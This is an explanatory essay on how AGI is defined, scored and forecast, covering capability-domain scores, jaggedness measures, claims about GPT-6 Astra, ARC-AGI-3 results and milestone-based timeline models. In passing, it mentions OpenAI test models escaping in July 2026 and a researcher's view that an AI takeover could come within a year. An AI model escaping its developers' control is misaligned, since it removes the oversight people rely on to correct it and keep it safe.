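Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors had already published scores for two models in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on ability tests. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

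| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

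Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Another is what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign. He never fought there, so the question tests whether the model will make one up.

The total more than doubled between the two models, but a third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Such a model could read a novel on Monday and not know on Tuesday how it ended. Developers can work around this by feeding the earlier conversation back in, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call a "capability contortion". They argue that this workaround becomes expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

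"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its total score could mislead, since a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten domains equally. If memory storage, where GPT-5 scores 0%, counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to 44%.

Another limitation is that the score can't separate Competent from Expert or Exceptional on the Levels scale, because each domain is capped at 10%. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model that solved the hardest open problems in the subject would get the same 10%. The score can still show how much of an educated adult's range a system covers.

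The 57% score is also out of date. It describes a model from 2025, so it doesn't show how far current systems are from AGI. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected in April 2026 that GPT-5.4 would do better when it worked as an agent with tools, especially at memory, but he did not measure this.

### Measuring unevenness

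GPT-5's scores, from full marks to zero, are an example of jaggedness. A jagged system does some things as well as an expert and fails at others that most people find easy. People can't easily guess which are which. In a 2023 study, researchers found that how hard an office task seemed to people didn't predict whether AI could do it.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. Its lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, also led the Levels paper. Testers first choose whether to compare cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. Cognitive abilities make a short, stable list, but it is hard to tell what a low score means for someone's job. Practical skills are easier to understand, but one European catalogue lists about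 14,000 of them. Usage data show economic effects, but only after they have begun.

For each task *i*, the testers then calculate how far the system is from the human average, in standard deviations:

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the system's score and *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. They cut off values beyond a limit, such as 3 or −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. These numbers make up the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is their standard deviation:

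*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z̄*)² ],

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the *z* values.

The paper works this out for two Google models, using a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

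Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations above the human average at mathematics and about one below it at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both but improved more at the puzzles, so its index was about 0.6 lower. Morris and colleagues interpret this as Gemini becoming smoother, but stress that two tasks are only an illustration.

The example also shows that the index can mislead when a test has a maximum score. The competition has 15 problems, the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so a perfect paper is only 2.5 standard deviations above average. A machine that can prove new theorems therefore scores no higher than a talented teenager who answers everything correctly. As models approach that ceiling, improvement in other areas makes them look smoother, even if their real lead in mathematics is growing.

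The human averages also come from different groups: people the paper treats as experts for mathematics, and a more ordinary sample for the puzzles. If the testers had used ordinary adults for both, Gemini would probably have looked much better at mathematics, and its abilities would have looked more jagged.

A perfectly smooth system has an index of zero whether it is two standard deviations below people at everything or two above. The profile is therefore much more useful than the index, because it shows where a system is strong and where it is weak, which users and safety researchers need to know.

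Single scores for overall ability also hide differences between skills. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra ranked first with 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on mathematics. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164, so a company choosing a model for programming would have done better with Fable 5.1.

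### Can one level describe an uneven system?

A single level can describe the least that people should expect from a system across many tasks, but not the most it can do. Morris and colleagues now interpret the levels in roughly this way. In 2026 they describe an AGI level as a floor of general capability with spikes above it.

This reading is stricter than the 2023 paper's, which defined levels by performance on "most" tasks. If the floor covers every skill, a system has to pass all of them. But Morris and colleagues don't say how many tasks a system may do poorly before its floor drops, so the rule for passing is still unsettled.

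Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system, one much stronger at some tasks than others, will mostly work alongside people, who can fill in where it is weak. A system with more even abilities might change little until it became cheaper than a worker, and then replace people quickly. If this hypothesis is right, two systems at the same level could have quite different effects on employment.

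Morris and colleagues expect systems with an Emerging floor to affect society and safety less, even if they have great strengths, because a system needs some minimum of memory and planning before its strengths can have much effect. The escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 casts some doubt on this expectation and on the 2023 pairing of risks with levels.

The unevenness of AI systems' abilities may be temporary. Morris and colleagues expect it to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. Its level would then give nearly the same information as its profile of abilities, which is clearly not the case for the systems of late 2026.

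### The claims of September 2026

On September 6, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman of OpenAI had already told reporters that he personally believed it had. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions."

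Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, the "coffee test" and the employment test. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also chose ten tasks, of which a system should complete at least eight.

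The comparison has large gaps. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which checks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. It says other proposed dimensions of intelligence haven't been tested on Astra.

Scores on the abilities that people did test are hard to turn into percentiles. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very difficult questions from many academic subjects. The second score is lower but probably more impressive, because hardly anyone could answer most of those questions, while many office workers might do well on the first test. Matching either score to a level would require human scores on the same tasks.

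Forrester, a consultancy, thinks Astra is AGI but only barely Competent. It accuses independent critics of raising the standard for AGI, since several of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. This is a reasonable complaint about the ten tasks, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, which sets no criteria for AGI.

### One model, two scores

The best evidence about Astra's ability to learn comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

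Both numbers come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the other, an adapter for OpenAI's system, the model's hidden reasoning carries over between requests, and the software condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% on every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

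OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness.

ARC Prize reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, though, because a person playing a game doesn't forget their train of thought after every move and start again from their notes.

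ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so the comparison group resembles the "skilled adults" of the Levels scale. Astra therefore looks at least Competent at learning small games. It could be much better than that, but we can't tell from the median whether it would beat 90% of those people.

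ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Learning a game over a few hundred moves also differs from learning a job over a few months.

### Mathematics and office work

In mathematics, the leading systems are far beyond the Competent level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a long-unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow.

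An internal model that OpenAI considered more capable than Astra found that proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what several have achieved. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *“Why would you ruin your career?”*, that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If a system can include thousands of agents working together, its level depends on how many someone can afford to run.

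Two months later, the newest models still struggled with some ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's own index.

Together with METR's finding about judgement, this suggests that models are weakest where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. It doesn't prove that the models are below the median skilled adult, because Epoch chooses its researchers carefully and many people with relevant skills might not meet its standard either.

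Some experts have other doubts about Astra. Goertzel told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet first. Neither objection would lower Astra's level by much. Matching Goertzel is a much harder standard than reaching the 50th percentile, and the Levels scale measures what a system can do, regardless of how much it had to read first.

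### Which level?

Nobody has measured percentiles for the latest models across a broad set of tasks, so any placement is a judgement. The evidence suggests roughly the following for the best public systems of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2:

| Rule | Likely level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of tasks | Competent, possibly Expert | Strong at writing, mathematics, coding and short-term learning |
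| Nine in ten | Emerging or Competent | Depends on how many tasks need judgement, lasting memory or social skill |
| All tasks | Emerging | Weak at some tasks that skilled people do routinely, such as designing a useful test |

The answer in the middle row is the least certain, and the rule behind it seems closest to the intent of the Levels paper. That answer depends largely on learning, metacognition and social cognition, for which Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce. Such tests could settle more of the argument about AGI than another record in mathematics would.

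OpenAI claims that Astra likely marked the onset of AGI as defined in its charter. That definition corresponds to Exceptional, so the claim is more ambitious than any of these placements. The best models are probably at that level in mathematics and perhaps in parts of computer security, but the results from Epoch and METR make that unlikely for most economically valuable work. People who accepted the chatbots of 2023 as AGI would date its onset before Astra, and Huang's claim can't be checked because he didn't say what he meant.

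The choice of rule also determines how much progress the scale shows. In 2023, Morris and her co-authors rated ChatGPT as Emerging. Under the most lenient rule, the best systems have since risen one level, perhaps two. Under the strictest rule, they are still at Emerging, even though AI has gone from unreliable arithmetic to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in that time.

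## What happens to forecasts when one date becomes several milestones?

Most forecasts of AGI name a single year, and that year depends heavily on how the question defines AGI.

### One survey, two dates

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports both figures.

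The gap makes little sense as a prediction. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Grace and colleagues told people, in both questions, to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. Perhaps "every task" makes people imagine a clever program, while "every occupation" makes them imagine surgeons and plumbers.

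Both medians had also moved since the previous year's survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Rephrasing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. So a change of wording can shift a forecast about as much as the first median moved in the year that ChatGPT came out.

### Questions made of tests

A forecasting question can avoid vague wording by listing the tests a system must pass. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, "weakly general AI" means a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the site's harder question about AGI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, score highly on exam questions from many subjects and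 on programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

The model car test would not count under Morris and colleagues' principles, which exclude physical tasks. On Metaculus, it could delay the date when AGI counts as achieved by years, because a question like this resolves only when a system has passed every test. Suppose each of four tests has a 50% chance of being passed by 2030. The chance that all four are passed by then is only about 6% if the tests are independent, but 50% if they are always passed together.

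In a third Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Because this interval starts at the easier milestone, it can't be added to a forecast for the harder one.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, forecasts for thresholds of this kind have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even where the tests include robotics. The choice of definition therefore affects the forecast dates much more than the direction in which they have moved.

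### What experts expect

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in this survey, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

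This is close to Expert AGI on the Levels scale, but it fills two of the gaps in that definition by specifying what share of the tasks a system has to pass and taking the tasks from real occupations. A footnote to the results, however, describes the question as the first year a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which would be nearer to the Superhuman level.

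The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had a median of 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% sometime between those years.

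The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what level AI would have reached by 2040, rather than when it would reach a given level. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, which includes electricity, 24% to Level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to Level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans.

Experts saw a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, but their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Still, many of them seem to think AI could transform society before it meets a strict definition of AGI.

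### From coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, divides the way to ASI into milestones. Its best-known work is a detailed story about the near future by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027. The group has since built a model to date the steps. It uses these definitions:

| Milestone | Definition |
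|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

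The definitions of the coder and the researcher depend on how a company would choose between people and AI. They need no list of tasks or percentile, which avoids some of the trouble with the Levels scale. But a company can employ both and doesn't have to choose, so outsiders would have to guess what its managers would do.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI lies somewhere near the top of the Levels scale. The AI Futures Project calls this milestone "AGI" in its charts, while *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls it superintelligence. A newspaper could therefore report the same forecast as being about AGI or about superintelligence, and either headline would be defensible.

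In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave their own dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

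The three work together, use the same model and know the same evidence, yet their medians span more than two years. They nearly agree on how soon the coder might arrive, but differ by four decades on how late it might be. A single year for each person wouldn't show this. It would also leave out the forecasts' assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which a government would need to take into account if it used them to decide whether to regulate AI.

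### Dating the first milestone

The simplest version of the model for the Automated Coder uses "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If AI doubles their speed, the uplift is 2. The model assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially, so the time until the coder arrives is

*T* × log<sub>2</sub>[ (*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>now</sub> − 1) ],

where *U*<sub>now</sub> is the present uplift, *U*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at which the coder arrives, and *T* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

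The present uplift is hard to measure. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a typical figure of about 4, while an experiment by METR found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 would bring the date forward to September 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 would push it back to spring 2029.

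METR's time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but much harder to turn into a date. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in the early 2026 version of the AI Futures model, changing only the parameter that controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

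In August, the AI Futures Project added forecasting methods based on uplift and AI companies' revenue as alternatives to time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the parameters for all three. He hadn't calculated the results beforehand, but the group admits that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. It would have been a better test if three people who disagreed had each chosen the parameters for one method.

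### The November revision

Forecasts based on milestones can change quickly. The first version of AI Futures Project's new model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027.

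The largest change came on November 10. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. They all now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas three months earlier Lifland hadn't expected even the coder until January 2030. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

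They reached the new dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. From the thousands of possible futures that their model generates, they also kept only those in which AI had already sped up progress by 1.7 times. The median date for the researcher in those futures was February 2027.

This filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right. But even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The new median therefore comes from a small and unusual share of the model's futures, and the model had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the futures to match a lower speed-up in May, the dates became later.

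Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but changed his mind. He now thinks AI accounts for less of Anthropic's acceleration, because the company probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. He calculates that if that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, it alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24.

He also doubts the staff's own reports of how much AI helps them. If AI made researchers seven times faster, a company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI. He estimates that this means AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster. This comparison is a little unfair because the researchers were choosing between the latest AI and GPT-5.2, an older but still useful model, and the benefit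 over having no AI at all must be larger.

METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research. Tadepalli's best objection is that METR's estimate, even if exactly right, provides no evidence about the later milestones, because it doesn't cover how long a superhuman AI researcher would need to become an expert at everything else. People who expect ASI to take decades often think this is the slow step, because AI would have to collect data from hospitals, factories and courts, and can't do that by thinking faster.

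The objection is persuasive, and it shows why milestones are useful. Someone who had forecast only a date for ASI could respond to METR's report only by changing that date or keeping it. With milestones, a sceptic can accept an early date for the researcher and still defend a late one for the general expert. Other people have moved all their forecasts at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, but Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics.

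### Why medians don't add up

Adding the median forecast for AGI to the median forecast for the step from AGI to ASI can give a date for ASI that is wrong by many years.

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten years, and the further step to ASI has the same odds. The median for each step is one year, since more than half of the probability lies there. Adding the two medians gives two years.

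If the steps are independent, the chance that both take one year is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance that both take ten years is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In the remaining 48% of cases, one step takes one year and the other takes ten, for a total of 11 years.

| How the steps relate | 2 years in total | 11 years in total | 20 years in total | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 48% | 16% | 11 years |
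| Always both fast or both slow | 60% | 0% | 40% | 2 years |

The forecasts for the separate steps are the same in both cases, but the median total is two years when the steps are always fast or slow together and 11 years when they aren't. Adding the steps' medians gives two years, which is correct in the first case and nine years too short in the second.

The median also changes abruptly from one result to the other. It stays at 11 years until the chance of a fast second step, given a fast first one, rises above five in six (about 83%). Two forecasters who put that chance at 80% and 85% would nearly agree about AI but publish medians nine years apart.

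Averages are easier to combine because they can be added. Each step takes 4.6 years on average, so the total averages 9.2 years in both cases. But an average can mislead in a different way. In this example, the total is never actually 9.2 years, and a small chance of a century-long delay would raise the average a lot. The clearest report would give the whole distribution.

The time it takes to reach AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence are probably correlated. If AI research turns out to be easy, both steps will be short, and a shortage of chips or electricity would lengthen both. But if AGI arrives late because the right idea was missing, developers may by then have enormous numbers of chips, and could run so many copies of AGI that the second step is quick.

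The AI Futures model simulates all the steps together, so an assumption that makes one of them fast carries over to the next. According to the AI Futures Project, the most important assumption for the later steps is how quickly AI improves at research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising experiments. Kokotajlo's settings gave one year from the coder to ASI. When Lifland replaced only the research taste setting with his own, the gap grew to 1.75 years.

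Halstead worried that the model might leave out stages of research that have to happen one after another, so he adjusted a quarter of his simulations to allow at least six months between the coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The adjustment is a guess, but a forecaster who gave only a final date would have had no obvious way to include it.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

The AI Futures milestones mostly describe one route to ASI, in which AI automates coding, then AI research, then everything else. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes, which could operate at the same time.

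**Scaling** means making AGI better with more computing power. Chip performance for the same money improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on chips has grown about 2.5 times a year, and more efficient methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. At that rounded rate, effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten more years.

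Money is the obvious constraint, because spending can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for long. Energy and good training data could also run short, though models may be able to produce more data by practising in simulations and the real world. Diminishing returns might matter most. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much computing power, even this rapid growth would produce only one such gain a year.

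**A paradigm shift** would replace today's methods with better ones. It could keep progress going if the current methods reach their limits, which Genewein and colleagues think could happen by the end of the decade. But someone has to invent the better methods first. Past trends are little help in predicting when that will happen, especially since most efficiency gains so far have come from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

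**Collectives** of many AI agents might achieve together what none could achieve alone, as large organisations of people do. Running them costs a lot, and companies may prefer to use their computing power for research or for serving customers. The agents must also divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. OpenAI's 10,000 agents managed this for the Navier–Stokes problem, where a computer could check their proof. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a new school curriculum was good.

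An intelligence explosion would come from recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues note that self-reinforcing growth usually meets some limit and flattens into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when that would happen to AI research.

Some frictions would slow more than one route. A shortage of chips, for instance, would hold back bigger models, larger collectives and the experiments that recursive improvement needs. A shortage of ideas would slow collectives much less. So a forecast for ASI has to allow both for shared delays and for the chance that one route still works when another is blocked.

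The routes also make the order of the milestones less certain. A large collective might outperform human organisations at most work before any company would trade its best researchers for AI. Even on the recursive route, coding may not come first. Halstead mentions unpublished, preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. At the time, none of the three forecasters thought the coder had arrived.

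Genewein and colleagues think society may face a series of transformative changes, but some of these may not involve new levels of ability. Even if the best models stopped improving, falling costs could make their current abilities available to nearly everyone, a change Genewein and colleagues call "Cognitive Industrialization". A forecast that gave dates only for new abilities would miss this change. The Levels scale would miss it too, because a system stays at the same level even if its price falls by 99%.

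### Checking a forecast before the end

Forecasters can't score a forecast of ASI until ASI arrives or the date passes, but they can score forecasts of nearer milestones sooner. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the longest task, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within 18 minutes of the median forecast for the end of the year.

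That is one example of a wider pattern, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to suspect that the 2050 median is too late, but it isn't proof, because people can underestimate AI progress in software and still be right about how long the other 90th-percentile professions will take.

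The AI Futures Project can also compare its scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. 2027 was only the year the scenario's authors thought most likely for superintelligence, although critics often treat *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence will arrive that year. The authors' medians were later, because a long tail of late dates can put the median well after the most likely year.

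A forecast's grade also depends on which measure is used. In August, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the story. Both can be true because the first figure combines many measures and the second concerns only one. People who want to show that the forecast is failing or succeeding can usually find a milestone that supports them.

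To reduce that temptation, forecasters can state in advance which result would change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments do something similar, and reconsider plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Neither event has to count as AGI, and a government can prepare for both without deciding whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2050.

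## What would it take to show that a system outperforms all humans?

Anyone who predicts ASI needs some way of telling when it has arrived. On the Levels scale, someone would have to show that a general system outperforms 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues explain this as doing "a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match", which could mean at least three things:

1. The system is better than the best person at every task.
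2. It is better than the best person at most tasks.
3. It is better overall than any one person.

Suppose three people and three systems take tests in chess, translation and medical diagnosis, each marked out of 100.

| | Chess | Translation | Diagnosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Ben | 50 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Chloe | 50 | 50 | 95 | 65 |
| System A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
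| System B | 97 | 97 | 80 | 91.3 |
| System C | 97 | 97 | 0 | 64.7 |

System A is better overall than any of the three people, but at least one of them beats it at each task. System B beats the best person at two of the three tasks and has the highest average, but Chloe is better at diagnosis. System C also beats the best person at most tasks, but each of the three people has a slightly higher average.

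Morris and colleagues rate systems by their performance on most tasks, so the second claim is closest to their rule. The first is too strong to be useful. No machine can outperform someone who counts to ten without a mistake, so a single easy task on the list would make ASI impossible. A more sensible version would require the system to match the best person at each task, and to do better wherever there is room for improvement.

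The third claim depends on how much each task counts. System A's average is 80 whatever the weights, but Chloe's is higher if diagnosis counts for more than two-thirds of the total. *The Relativity of AGI* points out that there is no agreed way to combine human abilities, and it defines generality as average performance over a stated distribution of tasks. So anyone who says a machine is smarter overall than every person should publish the task weights.

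### Why a sample can't establish 100%

The obvious way to compare a system with humanity is to test some people and see whether any of them beat it. Suppose the system is truly better than a share *p* of people. If testers choose *n* people at random, the chance that it beats them all is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

A system that is better than 99% of people would beat all of 100 randomly chosen people 37% of the time, and all of 300 about 5% of the time. After 300 straight wins, testers can be fairly confident that fewer than one person in a hundred is better than the system, but they still can't say much about whether fewer than one in a thousand is.

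If a system outperforms everyone in a random sample, testers can be 95% sure that the share of people who could match it is below roughly three divided by the sample size. They would need to test about 3,000 people to rule out a share of one in a thousand, and about three million to rule out one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is still 8,000 people. To have a 95% chance of including the single best person, testers would have to test 95% of everyone.

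Rare skills are easier to test, because the scale compares a system only with people who have the skill. If 40 people can read some ancient script, testers can invite all 40. But an ASI has to do a wide range of tasks, and testing more tasks produces more false results. If, for each of 1,000 tasks, one person in a hundred is better than the system, and testers compare it with 300 randomly chosen people per task, it would still beat everyone tested on about 49 tasks.

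The best score in a sample also depends on how many people took the test, not only on how good they are, because a larger sample is more likely to include someone who scores high by luck. On a test of 20 true-or-false questions, someone who guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of a perfect score. Among three million guessers, about three would beat a system that got 19 right.

In a footnote to their plan for cognitive profiles, Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match or beat the highest human score on every faculty, but say the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Leaving one person out of a large sample barely changes the median, but it can change the maximum a lot if that person was the best. They also doubt that any practical sample would capture the full range of human ability. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties,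 they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

### Contests with champions

In chess, the rating list already identifies the strongest human players, which a random sample can't do. The list ranks players by their results in an enormous number of games, so a program that consistently beats the top few can very probably beat everyone below them too.

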